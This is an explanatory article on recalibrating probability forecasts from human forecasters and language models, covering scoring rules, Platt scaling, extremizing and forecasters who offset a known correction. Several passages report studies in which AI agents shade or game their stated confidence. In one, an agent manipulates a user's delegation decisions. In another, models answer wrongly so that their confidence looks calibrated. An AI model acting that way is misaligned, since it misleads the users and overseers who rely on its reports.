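# How forecasters and AI models respond when they know their probabilities will be recalibrated

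## Recalibration and the forecaster who knows about it

A probability forecast states how likely an event is. People who rely on such forecasts often find that the probabilities are wrong in a consistent way, and recalibration means correcting them with a rule learned from past forecasts and outcomes. Suppose a forecaster says 69% for events that happen 80% of the time. Someone who uses her forecasts notices the gap in past records and starts reading her 69% as 80%. Her 69% is the raw report, the 80% is the corrected report, and the rule that converts one to the other is the recalibration map. The correction works well as long as she keeps saying 69% for the same events, but she may stop doing so once she learns about it.

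The forecaster might conclude that she has been too timid and start saying 80%. The user's rule, extended to other values in the usual way, then turns 80% into 92%, which is too high. Or she might stand by her 69%, think the rule mistaken, and say 61% so that the rule turns it into 69%. The user then acts on 69% for events that happen 80% of the time, which is the error the rule was meant to remove. Changing the raw report in advance to offset an expected correction is called pre-compensation. Moving to 80% is an improvement in her forecasting rather than pre-compensation, but it also makes the user's correction wrong.

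### Calibration, resolution and scores

A forecaster is calibrated if the events to which she gives probability p happen a fraction p of the time. In the standard illustration, from the statistician Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, 30% of the events that a forecaster puts at 30% should occur in the long run. If she says 30% on 200 occasions, about 60 of the events should happen. Calibration is therefore a property of a batch of forecasts. As the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out, about 30% of the events that a perfectly calibrated forecaster puts at 0.7 will fail to happen, so one failure doesn't show that she is miscalibrated.

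Calibration is also easy to achieve. The home team won 53% of games in the National Hockey League's 2020–21 season, and Guthrie and Franck (2023) observe in *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* that a forecaster who says 53% before every game is well calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell one game from another. The equivalent in weather forecasting is the climatological forecast, which repeats the historical frequency for the date. The 53% forecaster lacks resolution, the degree to which forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not.

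The Brier score brings both properties into one number. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not; lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 costs 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, and a forecaster who always says 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens. If one groups forecasts by the probability stated, the average Brier score splits into three parts:

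Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the probability the forecaster gave for each group and how often the events in that group happened. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall base rate. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate. For the hockey season, it is 0.53 × 0.47, or about 0.249. The table adds two invented forecasters to the one who repeats the base rate. Both can split the games into two halves, with the home team winning 73% of the time in one and 33% in the other, but one of them gives probabilities that are less extreme than those frequencies.

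| Forecaster | Reports | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the base rate | 0.53 | 0 | 0 | 0.249 |
| Sorts games, timid | 0.43 and 0.63 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.219 |
| Sorts games, calibrated | 0.33 and 0.73 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.209 |

Recalibration can turn the timid forecaster's reports into the calibrated forecaster's, because she still gives different probabilities for the two kinds of game. It can't help the forecaster who always reports 0.53. A map that preserves the order of forecasts doesn't change how well they discriminate, so any resolution in the corrected reports must already be present in the raw ones.

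The Brier score is strictly proper, which matters to anyone who uses it to pay or train a forecaster. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what she believes, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Suppose she believes 0.8. If she reports 0.8, her expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.160. If she reports 0.69 it is 0.172, and if she reports 0.92 it is 0.174. Misreporting always raises the expected score by the squared distance between report and belief. The absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not a proper score. With a belief of 0.8, an honest report has an expected penalty of 0.32 and a report of 1 has only 0.20, so the forecaster does best to feign certainty. Strict properness makes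 honesty optimal only for the number that the rule actually scores. If somebody scores the corrected report instead, the best raw report is generally no longer the belief.

### The usual form of the map

Most recalibration maps are straight lines on the scale of log odds. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), so 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4 to 1, and the log odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio, here 1.39. A probability of 0.5 has log odds of 0, and 0.2 has −1.39. The scale stretches out near certainty: the step from 0.98 to 0.99 doubles the odds and covers 0.70 units, more than the 0.41 units between 0.5 and 0.6. The map is

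corrected log odds = a × raw log odds + b

With a = 1 and b = 0, recalibration changes nothing. A slope a above 1 moves probabilities away from 0.5, which forecasters call extremizing. A slope between 0 and 1 moves them toward 0.5. The intercept b raises or lowers every probability to correct for a forecaster who leans toward yes or no. The next table shows what some settings do.

| Raw report | a = 1.73, b = 0 | a = 0.5, b = 0 | a = 1, b = 0.5 |
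|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8% | 33% | 29% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 69% | 80% | 60% | 79% |
| 90% | 98% | 75% | 94% |

The first setting is the user's rule from the opening case. When the slope and intercept both differ from their neutral values, the probability that recalibration leaves unchanged is no longer 50%. For the timid hockey forecaster, a slope of about 2.1 and an intercept of about −0.12 change a forecast of 43% to 33% and one of 63% to 73%.

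The slope and intercept that best fit a record of forecasts and outcomes also describe the forecaster's errors. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) uses the map this way on prediction markets, where traders' prices serve as probabilities. A slope below 1 means that prices are too extreme, and the intercept measures bias toward one side. Psychologists have used the same formula to correct the judgments of human forecasters, who make both kinds of error, as do machines.

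In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) describe a system in which several language-model agents search the news and forecast separately, and a supervising agent then reconciles their forecasts into a single probability. They found that language models hedge toward 0.5, so that an event with a true probability of 0.85 may get a forecast of 0.6, and they suspect that training on human ratings causes this. Multiplying the log odds by √3, about 1.73, lowered the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076 on a benchmark of 498 questions. This is a useful gain, but it only partly corrects the hedging they describe. The multiplier raises 0.6 only to 0.67, and reaching 0.85 would take a multiplier above 4. It also worsens any forecast that is on the wrong side of 0.5.

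On factual questions, the error tends to run in the opposite direction. *BAS* (2026), a study of stated confidence (the probability a language model gives that its own answer is right), found models heavily overconfident on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. It also found that a correction learned from a validation set cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 60–90 percentage points to low single digits. Reductions this large explain why people recalibrate, but a small gap doesn't show that the corrected confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, since a model that gave its average accuracy as its confidence on every question would have no gap.

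A recalibration map that helps one system can make another's forecasts worse. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), some of whom also built the AIA Forecaster, applied the same slope of √3 to a forecaster built on GPT-5.1, and its Brier score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542. They treated the raw forecasts as fixed inputs, so the forecaster could not have been reacting to the correction. The most likely explanation is that its forecasts on these questions did not need that much extremizing. A failed correction is therefore not enough to show that a forecaster has adjusted to it.

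### How a report comes to depend on the correction

Forecasters can most simply take recalibration into account when someone tells them about it. A consultant who hears that a client adds ten points to every estimate can subtract ten points. A language model can learn the same thing from its instructions or from a document it reads, but whether it acts on the information has to be tested. The forecaster also needs a reason to care about the corrected number, such as wanting to inform the user accurately or wanting to get something approved. *The Confidence Game* (2026) studies an AI agent with the second kind of motive, which reports its confidence to a user who decides whether to delegate to it. On real tasks, strategic incentives made the agent's confidence both less calibrated and less informative. In the study's model of this interaction, the agent can also manipulate the user less visibly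 by getting itself rejected, which keeps the user from collecting evidence about it. That would also damage the record from which the user might learn a correction.

A forecaster can learn to adjust her reports to a recalibration map that nobody has disclosed to her, by seeing month after month how users act on her numbers and how they treat her afterwards. *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2004) presents a theory in which reputation works this way among economic forecasters. They choose their reports to convince the market that they are well informed, and the market judges their talent by comparing forecasts with outcomes. Checking calibration may not keep such a forecaster honest. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) considers an expert who knows the process that generates the events, can pass any statistical test, and has a stake in what the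 listener does, like an analyst who earns a commission when clients buy. This expert can still gain by forecasting strategically, so a clean calibration record is weaker evidence of candor than it looks.

Training can lead a language model to adjust for recalibration even if the model has no knowledge of it and no experience of users. In reinforcement learning, a developer has the model produce many outputs and adjusts it so that outputs with high reward become more likely. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes one such method, which asks for an answer and a confidence, and bases the reward on both the correctness of the answer and a proper score of the confidence. If the developer scores the confidence as the model states it, the reward favors calibrated raw reports. If the developer applies a recalibration map before scoring, the reward favors the raw number that scores best after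 the map. With the slope of √3 and the Brier score, a model that is right 80% of the time gets the highest expected reward by stating 69%, and training will tend to push it toward that number even if no text it has seen mentions a correction.

The reward can also depend on what happens after the report. In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) analyze an agent that is rewarded both for calibration and for acting without human permission, where permission depends on its stated confidence. They prove that the report that earns the most reward is then no longer truthful. They stress that this result follows from the shape of the reward and holds for both a reasoning agent and a network trained by gradient descent. In their view, correcting the stated confidence afterwards does not remove the conflict between the two rewards.

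Training can also shift raw reports less deliberately. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared five proper scoring rules as rewards for the same base model and found that even variants with similar Brier scores differed in calibration and in how they used the probability scale. All five rules reward honesty in theory, but a calibration map that suits one of the resulting models may not suit another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) reports that the scores of reward models, the separate networks that grade outputs during training, drift as training proceeds, which invalidates a calibration map made from earlier checkpoints. Unlike a weather forecaster, who can't change the weather, a model that states confidence in its own answers can change the answers. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*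 (2026) shows experimentally that some rewards lead models to answer wrongly so that their stated confidence is calibrated.

### What the user has to find out

Anyone who corrects a forecaster's reports needs to ask whether the forecaster will change them in response to the correction and, if so, whether the corrected numbers will still be right.

Knowing whether a forecaster changed her raw report doesn't tell us whether the corrected report is accurate. Suppose a calibrated forecaster whose estimate is 80% joins a team whose manager extremizes everybody's forecasts by multiplying their log-odds by √3. Her 80% becomes 92%. If she learns of the correction and reports 69% instead, the corrected report is the right 80%. Her pre-compensation cancels a correction she never needed, but it works only while that correction stays in place, and a colleague who takes her raw 69% at face value gets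 the wrong number.

Good forecasts need resolution as well as calibration, meaning they must distinguish answers that are more likely to be correct from those that are less likely. Suppose a model's answers fall into two equally large groups, one correct 70% of the time and the other 90%, and a user accepts only answers whose stated confidence clears a threshold. If the model learns to state 95% for both groups, a user with fresh records can map 95% to 80% and fully restore calibration. But the user still can't tell the groups apart from the stated confidence, and the best achievable Brier score has risen from 0.15 to 0.16, where lower is better. This is bunching, in which different beliefs lead to the same report, and no later correction can separate them.

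## Estimating the correction from past forecasts

To estimate a recalibration map, the user needs a record of each raw report and its outcome. Suppose the timid forecaster said 69% for 100 events, of which 80 happened, and 31% for another 100, of which 20 happened. Suppose also that she is passive, meaning that she doesn't know about the correction and keeps forecasting as before. A map fitted to her record can still fail on her next forecasts, and the user may then suspect her of adjusting her reports when the error is in the map.

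### Fitting the map

The usual method is Platt scaling, which John Platt proposed in 1999 for turning a classifier's scores into probabilities. It finds the slope a and intercept b of the line in log odds that best fits the record. Psychologists call the same line the linear log odds function. The procedure has four steps:

1. Convert each raw report to log odds. Reports of exactly 0 or 1 have no finite log odds, so the user first moves them inward, for example to 0.001 and 0.999.
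2. Choose trial values of a and b and compute the corrected reports.
3. Calculate the log loss of each corrected report, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened, and take the average.
4. Change a and b until the average log loss stops falling.

In this record, the uncorrected reports (a = 1, b = 0) have an average log loss of 0.531. The best slope, about 1.73, lowers the loss to 0.500 and turns 69% into 80% and 31% into 20%. With a slope of 2.5, the loss is 0.527. Some users minimize the Brier score instead. Others fix b at 0 and fit only the slope, which needs less data but can't correct a lean toward yes or no.

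Each outcome carries little information, so even two parameters are hard to estimate precisely. If the 200 outcomes are independent, the standard error of the slope is about 0.22, so the record is compatible with slopes from roughly 1.3 to 2.2. With 50 forecasts in the same proportions, the range is about 0.9 to 2.6, and the user can't rule out that the forecaster needed no correction.

A record of past forecasts holds less information than its size suggests when many of the questions are related. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested recalibration maps by leaving out one forecast at a time and fitting to the rest. Forecasts of the same question for other dates could stay in the fitting data, so Murphy warns that the results may be optimistic. Leaving out all forecasts of a question together is a better test of how a map will do on new questions.

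Isotonic regression drops the straight line and assumes only that a higher raw report should never get a lower corrected one. The user sorts the forecasts by raw report and computes how often the events at each level happened. Wherever a higher level has a lower frequency than the one below it, the user merges the two. Suppose a forecaster gives 20 reports at each of four levels:

| Raw report | Events that happened | Frequency | Corrected report |
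|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 of 20 | 45% | 45% |
| 60% | 13 of 20 | 65% | 60% |
| 70% | 11 of 20 | 55% | 60% |
| 80% | 17 of 20 | 85% | 85% |

The method can fit a bend that a straight line would miss, but it can also fit noise. Here it corrects reports of 60% and 70% to the same probability because of a few outcomes. If the forecaster could tell those events apart, the correction removes some of her resolution. The method needs enough outcomes at every level of the scale, whereas Platt scaling can use reports at one level to estimate the correction at another.

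Alur and colleagues compared the methods on the AIA Forecaster's benchmark, where the uncorrected average of ten model runs had a Brier score of 0.1140. For the column on the same benchmark, they corrected the forecast for each question with a map fitted to the other questions.

| Method | Fixed slope of √3 | Fitted on the same benchmark | Fitted on another benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
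| Isotonic regression | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Ordinary least squares | – | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

Isotonic regression did worse than Platt scaling in both settings, probably because a few hundred questions are too few for such a flexible method. The source of the past forecasts mattered at least as much as the choice of method. When the slope came from another benchmark, Platt scaling lost about half of its gain and did worse than a constant fitted to neither set of questions.

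### Why group forecasts come out too timid

The constant √3 comes from research on group forecasts, which need extremizing for reasons that don't apply to a single forecaster. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) attributes the underconfidence of averaged forecasts to two distortions.

One reason the average forecast tends to be too close to 50% is that the probability scale is compressed at its ends. Suppose the right probability is 95% and two forecasters err by equal amounts in log odds, one up to 99% and the other down to 72%. Their average is 86%. A forecast can be at most five points too high but much further too low, so random error pulls the average toward 50%. Baron and colleagues note that the median avoids this effect, and arguably so does the average of the log odds, which in this example corresponds to exactly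 95%.

*Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (Han and Budescu, 2022) describes the other distortion as a tendency to mix one's own confidence with confidence in the best possible forecast, so that forecasts become less extreme the more information a judge feels is missing. Suppose an event starts at even odds and two forecasters each hold a separate piece of evidence that favors it 3 to 1. Each correctly reports 75% given what she knows, but someone with both pieces would have odds of 9 to 1, or 90%. The average of the two reports is still 75%, and doubling its log odds gives 90%. If both forecasters had read the same evidence, 75% would already have been right. The proper slope therefore depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps, which can't be determined from the reports alone.

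The correction can also go in the wrong direction. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* (2016) points out that, strictly speaking, extremizing should move a forecast away from the prior probability rather than toward the nearest end of the scale. Suppose an event has a prior probability of 10%, and each of two forecasters has separate evidence that multiplies its odds by 4. Each reports 31%, but their combined evidence supports 64%. A map that doubles the log odds lowers 31% to 16%, even though both forecasters' evidence favored the event.

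The computer scientists Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden looked for a factor that doesn't depend on a record of past forecasts. In a comment on Sevilla's *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* (2021), Neyman describes their argument as a contest. A user picks a rule for combining estimates, and an adversary then distributes information among the experts so that the rule does as badly as possible. The adversary's one constraint is roughly that each additional expert adds less information than the one before. Neyman and Roughgarden judge the rule by how close its squared error comes to that of an imaginary expert who knows everything the group knows. The factor with the best guarantee approaches √3 as the group grows.

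This factor protects against the worst case, and a typical group may need a different one. Neyman had reservations about Sevilla's use of the result. The theory deals with estimates of quantities rather than log odds, and it isn't clear that its measure of success is the one users care about. He thinks the factor should ultimately come from data. He also suspects that forecasts close together need less extremizing, because the forecasters probably share information.

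Sevilla had doubted the earlier successes of extremizing because researchers had chosen the best factor after seeing the outcomes, which can make any adjustable method look good. He then tried Neyman's factor on 899 resolved questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. With recent forecasts weighted more heavily, it lowered the Brier score of the average log odds from 0.116 to 0.111, matching the score from a factor of 1.55 chosen in hindsight. Overfitting therefore doesn't explain the improvement on these questions, but other crowds may not be equally underconfident. The case for extremizing is also weaker when forecasters can see one another's forecasts, because they then share more information.

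Han and Budescu found no common correction factor among economists in the European Central Bank's survey, who spread probabilities over ranges of inflation, growth and unemployment. For each forecast, they computed the slope that would have given the best score. The median was 0.91 for inflation, 1.05 for growth and 0.73 for unemployment, so the typical forecast needed little adjustment in either direction, but a minority of huge values pulled all three means above 5. Each slope was chosen to suit one known outcome and reflects luck as well as bias, so these numbers overstate how much the experts differ. Even so, they give little support for applying one preset factor to everyone. All these arguments also depend on members reporting what they believe, and a member who knows that someone will extremize the average may have reason not to.

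### One map for every event

When a user applies a fitted map to several related events, the corrected probabilities can be incoherent, meaning that they violate the laws of probability. Suppose five candidates are running, exactly one must win, and the forecaster gives each a probability of 0.2. If the map turns 0.2 into 0.3, the five corrected probabilities sum to 1.5 instead of 1.

Changing the map doesn't help. In *A cautionary note on global recalibration*, Kadane and Fischhoff (2013) prove a result that Kadane and Sarah Lichtenstein reached in preliminary form in 1982. It assumes that a map f depends only on the raw probability and applies to every event, and that the reports are coherent both before and after correction.

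- Take n outcomes, exactly one of which must happen, each with a raw probability of 1/n. After correction each has f(1/n). The n corrected reports must sum to 1, so f(1/n) = 1/n.
- Now take the event that one of some k of these outcomes happens. Its raw probability is k/n and its corrected probability is f(k/n). Coherence requires this to equal the sum of the k corrected reports, so f(k/n) = k × 1/n = k/n.

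Every fraction between 0 and 1 has the form k/n, so the map changes nothing. The proof requires n equally likely outcomes for every n, which any continuous quantity can provide. For example, a forecaster with a smooth distribution for tomorrow's temperature can divide the possible temperatures into any number of equally likely intervals.

When there are only two outcomes, such as 80% and 20%, a Platt map with an intercept of 0 gives probabilities that still sum to 1, so the problem doesn't appear. With the five candidates, a slope of √3 turns each 20% into about 8%, and the sum falls to 42%. The user could rescale the results to sum to 1, but here that would return every candidate to 20% and undo the correction.

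Kadane and Fischhoff don't rule out all correction. If a weather forecaster predicts rain too often, the user can lower an 80% chance of rain to 70% and raise the matching 20% chance of a dry day to 30%. The user can't lower every 80% to 70%, because the forecaster sometimes gives a dry day 80% too. The theorem doesn't apply to a map for one kind of event stated in one direction, such as rain rather than no rain. Han and Budescu take a similar approach with their economists' inflation forecasts. They correct the probability that inflation falls below each boundary, then subtract to get the probability of each range, so the probabilities still sum to 1.

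Kadane and Fischhoff argue that if a single map covering every forecast really improves them, the raw reports were not coherent probabilities to begin with. They were answers on a scale that looks like probability, and such answers depend on how someone asks for them. In studies where people choose between two answers and state their confidence, they tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. A plausible explanation is that they start out expecting to get about 70% right and keep their stated confidence near that number. A map fitted to easy questions then raises confidence on hard questions, when it should lower it. Kadane and Fischhoff would rather improve the forecasts themselves, with prompt feedback and clear incentives for candor. They advise anyone who does recalibrate to match the conditions under which the past forecasts were made.

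Language models fit this reading. Yuan and colleagues asked their GPT-5.1 forecaster for the probabilities of events and, separately, of their opposites. The two probabilities often didn't sum to 1, and applying a slope of √3 increased the average squared discrepancy from 0.047 to 0.076. For example, if a model gives 60% to an event and 50% to its opposite, the slope raises the 60% to 67% and leaves the 50% unchanged, so the sum rises from 110% to 117%.

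### Why the forecaster has not corrected herself

If the user can see from the record that a forecast of 69% should be read as 80%, the forecaster can see it too, and it is puzzling that she hasn't made the correction herself. Seidenfeld (2022), in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (first published in 1985), answers that a coherent forecaster who sees the outcomes has, in her own view, nothing left to correct.

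The answer rests on Dawid's theorem that a coherent forecaster expects to be well calibrated. Each of her forecasts already takes account of every outcome she has seen. If she thought that the events she was about to put at 69% would happen 80% of the time, she would forecast 80% instead. She is therefore almost certain that her errors will average out in the long run, in any group of forecasts picked out in advance. Two coherent forecasters who disagree will each be almost certain of this about their own forecasts, so Seidenfeld concludes that long-run calibration gives no reason to prefer one opinion to the other.

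She may be wrong despite her certainty, but it does mean that a user who corrects her must have something she lacks. The user may have kept a record of past forecasts that she never saw, or she may have seen it and failed to learn from it. They may also disagree about whether the past forecasts resemble the next one. The record alone can't settle that disagreement, because she can accept every number in it and still keep her 69%.

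She may have good reason to. Seidenfeld also objects to calibration surveys that ignore the connections between questions. Suppose she gave 70% to each of 50 local election results, and a national swing then carried 45 of them. The calibration curve shows events at 70% happening 90% of the time, but the user has seen one swing rather than 50 independent outcomes. She is right to leave her next forecast alone, and a user who fits a map to that election will overcorrect it. (Seidenfeld adds that judging forecasters on calibration over a short run tempts them to hedge.)

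A deployed language model with fixed weights receives no information about how its forecasts turned out unless someone puts the outcomes in its prompt, so the user often has information that the model lacks. This advantage can disappear when a developer trains the next version on resolved questions. The new model's forecasts may then already include the correction that the user is still applying.

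### Correcting language models in practice

Alur and colleagues turned to statistical correction after finding that changing the prompt did little to stop models from hedging. Some of the hedging is visible in the models' written reasoning. In a retrospective test that allowed only information up to July 21, 2024, OpenAI's o3 forecast whether a swimming world record would survive another month. It noted a very low historical rate of record-breaking, then cut its forecast from 98% to 97% to allow for unknowns. The Paris Olympics fell within that month, which makes the example weaker evidence of hedging. Better evidence is that extremizing improved the scores, with the largest gains on forecasts of 20–40% and 60–80%.

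It isn't clear from those scores why the forecasts were too close to 50%. The team suspects that training on human ratings is the cause, but the forecasts it corrected when comparing methods were averages of ten runs, and averaging also pulls probabilities toward 50%, for the first of Baron's reasons. The team also found that a slope of 1.72 worked best for the median forecasts of superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments), and training on ratings can't explain that result. In hindsight, the best slope for the AIA Forecaster was 2.27, but the team kept √3 to avoid tuning its system to the benchmark.

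Murphy tried to fit the correction to the kind of question. His system, an agent that searches the web and keeps a written summary of its evidence, answered questions from nine sources in ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark. He fitted one slope and one intercept for all the sources, plus an offset for each, with a penalty that kept the offsets small. Forecasts tended to be overconfident on questions from the prediction market Polymarket and underconfident on those from DBnomics, a database of statistical series. Correcting by source respects the limit that Kadane and Fischhoff describe, provided that the questions within a source run in the same direction. But an offset shifts all of a source's forecasts by the same amount in log odds, so it can correct a lean toward yes but not hedging on both sides of 50%.

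The gains were small. In preliminary runs with Kimi K2.5, per-source scaling did slightly better than ordinary Platt scaling, which did slightly better than no correction. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, Murphy found no overall improvement distinguishable from chance. Recalibration can't help much when a model needs little correction, and each added parameter increases the risk of fitting noise.

In the test by Yuan and colleagues, the slope of √3 raised the Brier score by 1.7%, which shows how poorly a factor can travel. The test covered 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, the benchmark on which the same slope had helped the AIA Forecaster, but much else had changed:

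- GPT-5.1 had replaced o3 as the underlying model.
- The forecasts came from single runs, so there was no averaging to compress them, and Neyman and Roughgarden's argument about groups gave no reason to extremize them.
- The prompt told the model that it was a well-calibrated forecaster and that its score would penalize overconfidence.

The test doesn't isolate which of these mattered. It also doesn't show that the forecasts needed no extremizing. Suppose a model assigns 69% to events that happen 74% of the time. A slope of 1.3 would correct this, but a slope of √3 would raise the forecast to 80%, which is further from 74% than the original was.

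### When the map is out of date

A correction map describes a particular forecaster, way of asking and set of questions at the time of the record. If any of these changes, the corrected reports can be wrong in the same way as if the forecaster had adjusted for the correction. The table shows how the user's slope of √3 works after several such changes.

| What happened after fitting | Raw report | Frequency of events | Corrected report |
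|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 80% | 80% |
| Forecaster stands by 69% and offsets the map | 61% | 80% | 69% |
| New model version hedges more | 61% | 80% | 69% |
| Forecaster learns from her record | 80% | 80% | 92% |
| New model version is better calibrated | 80% | 80% | 92% |
| Questions become harder | 69% | 69% | 80% |

If raw reports fall from 69% to 61% after a user announces an extremizing map, the forecaster may be pre-compensating, but a more cautious model released the same week or a new prompt could cause the same drop. The map may also have been wrong from the start. A user who tries several maps and keeps the one with the best past score will usually see it do worse on new questions, even if the forecaster hasn't changed. To distinguish pre-compensation from other changes in the forecaster, the user has to compare reports made with and without knowledge of the map.

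If the new model simply hedges more, the user can refit the correction, and the new slope of 3 will turn the model's 61% back into 80% and keep working. If the forecaster is offsetting the correction because she believes the probability is 69%, refitting gives her a new correction to offset, and her next report will be 57%.

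## Working out the best report under a known correction

A forecaster who knows the recalibration map can work out her best raw report. Suppose she believes an event has an 80% chance, and the user will multiply her log odds by √3. She should report 80% if her employer scores her raw report, but 69% if the employer scores the recalibrated number, because the map turns 69% into 80%.

### Scoring the raw report or the corrected report

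Call her belief p, her raw report r and the map g, so that the user reads g(r). When the employer applies a strictly proper score to the raw report, her expected score depends only on r and p, so her best report is r = p whatever g is. With a slope of √3, the user reads 92%, which is too high if she is calibrated, but the error doesn't affect her score. She might still adjust her report if she also cares about what the user reads.

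Now suppose the employer applies the same score to g(r). Strict properness then implies that her expected score is best when g(r) = p. She should report whatever number the map turns into her belief, which is r = g⁻¹(p), where g⁻¹ is the inverse of the map. For a map that is a straight line in log odds, she subtracts the intercept and divides by the slope:

log odds of best report = (log odds of belief − b) / a

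A belief of 80% has log odds of 1.39. Dividing by √3 gives 0.80, so her best report is 69%. The user's map multiplies the log odds by √3, which returns them to 1.39, or 80%. If she had reported 80% instead, the employer would have scored a forecast of 92%. The table gives her best report for other beliefs, and what the user would read if she reported each belief unchanged.

| Belief | Best raw report when the employer scores the corrected one | Corrected report if she states her belief |
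|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 56% | 67% |
| 70% | 62% | 81% |
| 80% | 69% | 92% |
| 90% | 78% | 98% |
| 99% | 93% | over 99.9% |

This table is the same for any strictly proper score. The corrected number that the user reads is also the same for any map the forecaster can invert, because she chooses the report that the map will turn into her own belief. The user could have obtained the same number by dropping the map and scoring the raw report. The corrected number is therefore only as well calibrated as the forecaster's beliefs, and if those are too timid, the user is back to reading timid forecasts.

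For this to work, she has to know the map, and the map has to turn different reports into different numbers. Her reporting scale must be fine enough to include the number she wants to report. The map also must not change between her report and its use, or from one batch of forecasts to the next. In practice, users often violate at least one of these conditions.

### Uncertainty about the map

Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the employer will score her raw report and that the employer will correct it first with the slope of √3. Under the Brier score she wants to keep both possible numbers close to 80%, so she minimizes

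½(r − 0.8)² + ½(g(r) − 0.8)²

The forecaster's expected Brier score is lowest when she reports about 74%. The user then reads 74% if nobody applies the map and 86% if somebody does. Neither number matches her own probability, but reporting 74% adds only 0.0036 to her expected score, compared with 0.0068 for reporting 80% and 0.0060 for reporting 69%. If she puts the chance of a correction at 10%, her best report is 79%, and at 90% it is 70%.

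Her report now depends on which strictly proper score she expects to be scored by. Under the log loss, the best compromise at even odds is about 73% rather than 74%. A higher belief still always leads to a higher report, so the user could recover her belief from the 74%, but would need to know which score she had in mind and how likely she thought the correction was.

The same arithmetic applies to a forecaster who knows for certain that her employer will score the raw report and a client will read the corrected one. If she cares equally about the squared error of each, she too will report 74%. A scoring rule that rewards honest raw reports therefore won't always keep her from adjusting hers.

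She may also know that a correction is coming but not how strong it is. A record of 200 forecasts, as in the example of the timid forecaster, leaves the fitted slope uncertain between roughly 1.3 and 2.2. If she guesses √3 and reports 69%, a slope of 1.3 gives the user 74% and a slope of 2.2 gives 85%. If the user keeps the map secret to discourage pre-compensation, she may therefore still adjust her forecasts, but by the wrong amount.

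### Maps and scales that block the exact report

Isotonic regression often produces maps with no inverse. The map fitted earlier to reports at four levels corrected 50% to 45%, both 60% and 70% to 60%, and 80% to 85%. Suppose the forecaster can use only those four levels and her employer scores the corrected report. If her belief is 72%, her best corrected report is 60%, which is 12 points away, while 85% is 13 points away. If her belief is 73%, she does better with 85%. This one-point change in belief moves the corrected report by 25 points, while all beliefs from 53% to 72% are bunched at a corrected 60%, partly because of the map itself.

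A coarse reporting scale has a similar effect even when the map has an inverse. If forecasters can report only multiples of 10%, the slope of √3 turns reports in the upper half of the scale into 50%, 67%, 81%, 92%, 98% and 100%. A forecaster who believes 75% will report 70%, and the user will read 81%. Extremizing spreads out reports in the middle of the scale and squeezes them together near the ends. The step from 50% to 55% grows to almost nine points, while the step from 90% to 95% shrinks to less than two. Rounding therefore does the most damage to reports near 50%, and forecasters who offset an extremizing map move their reports closer to 50%.

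### What happens when the user refits

Refitting the map on new records does no harm if the forecaster is calibrated and offsets the map exactly. In the new records, events she reported at 69% happened 80% of the time, so refitting produces √3 again and neither she nor the user has a reason to change anything.

The outcome differs if she is underconfident and wants the user to end up with her usual number. Suppose that events she puts at 80% happen 92% of the time and those she puts at 70% happen 81% of the time, with the same pattern below 50%. The user fits a slope of √3 to her honest reports. She considers the correction a mistake, so she lowers her reports until the user again reads 80% and 70%. Her lower reports need a steeper map, and when the user fits one from new records, she offsets that too.

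| Round | Slope in use | Report for a belief of 80% | Report for a belief of 70% | Slope fitted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any correction | 1 | 80% | 70% | 1.7 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 69% | 62% | 3.0 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 61% | 57% | 5.2 |
| 3 | 5.2 | 57% | 54% | 9.0 |
| 4 | 9.0 | 54% | 52% | 15.6 |

In every round the user reads 80% for events that happen 92% of the time, so refitting never reduces the error. The raw reports also move toward 50%, and small mistakes in them begin to matter. A slope of 9 turns a report of 54% into 81% and a report of 55% into 86%.

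Rounding eventually destroys information. If she reports in steps of five points, both beliefs lead to a report of 55% in the third round. The user can no longer tell events that happen 92% of the time from those that happen 81% of the time, and if the two are equally common, the best available correction for both is 86%. In the fourth round, the reports for beliefs of 70% and 30% both round to 50%, so events with frequencies of 81% and 19% get the same forecast.

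An overconfident forecaster who wants the corrected forecast to match her usual number moves her reports the other way. Suppose the events she puts at 80% happen only 67% of the time, and the user fits a slope of 0.5. She then reports 94% so that the correction returns 80%. The user refits and gets a slope of 0.25, so she reports 99.6%, and her reports bunch at the top of the scale.

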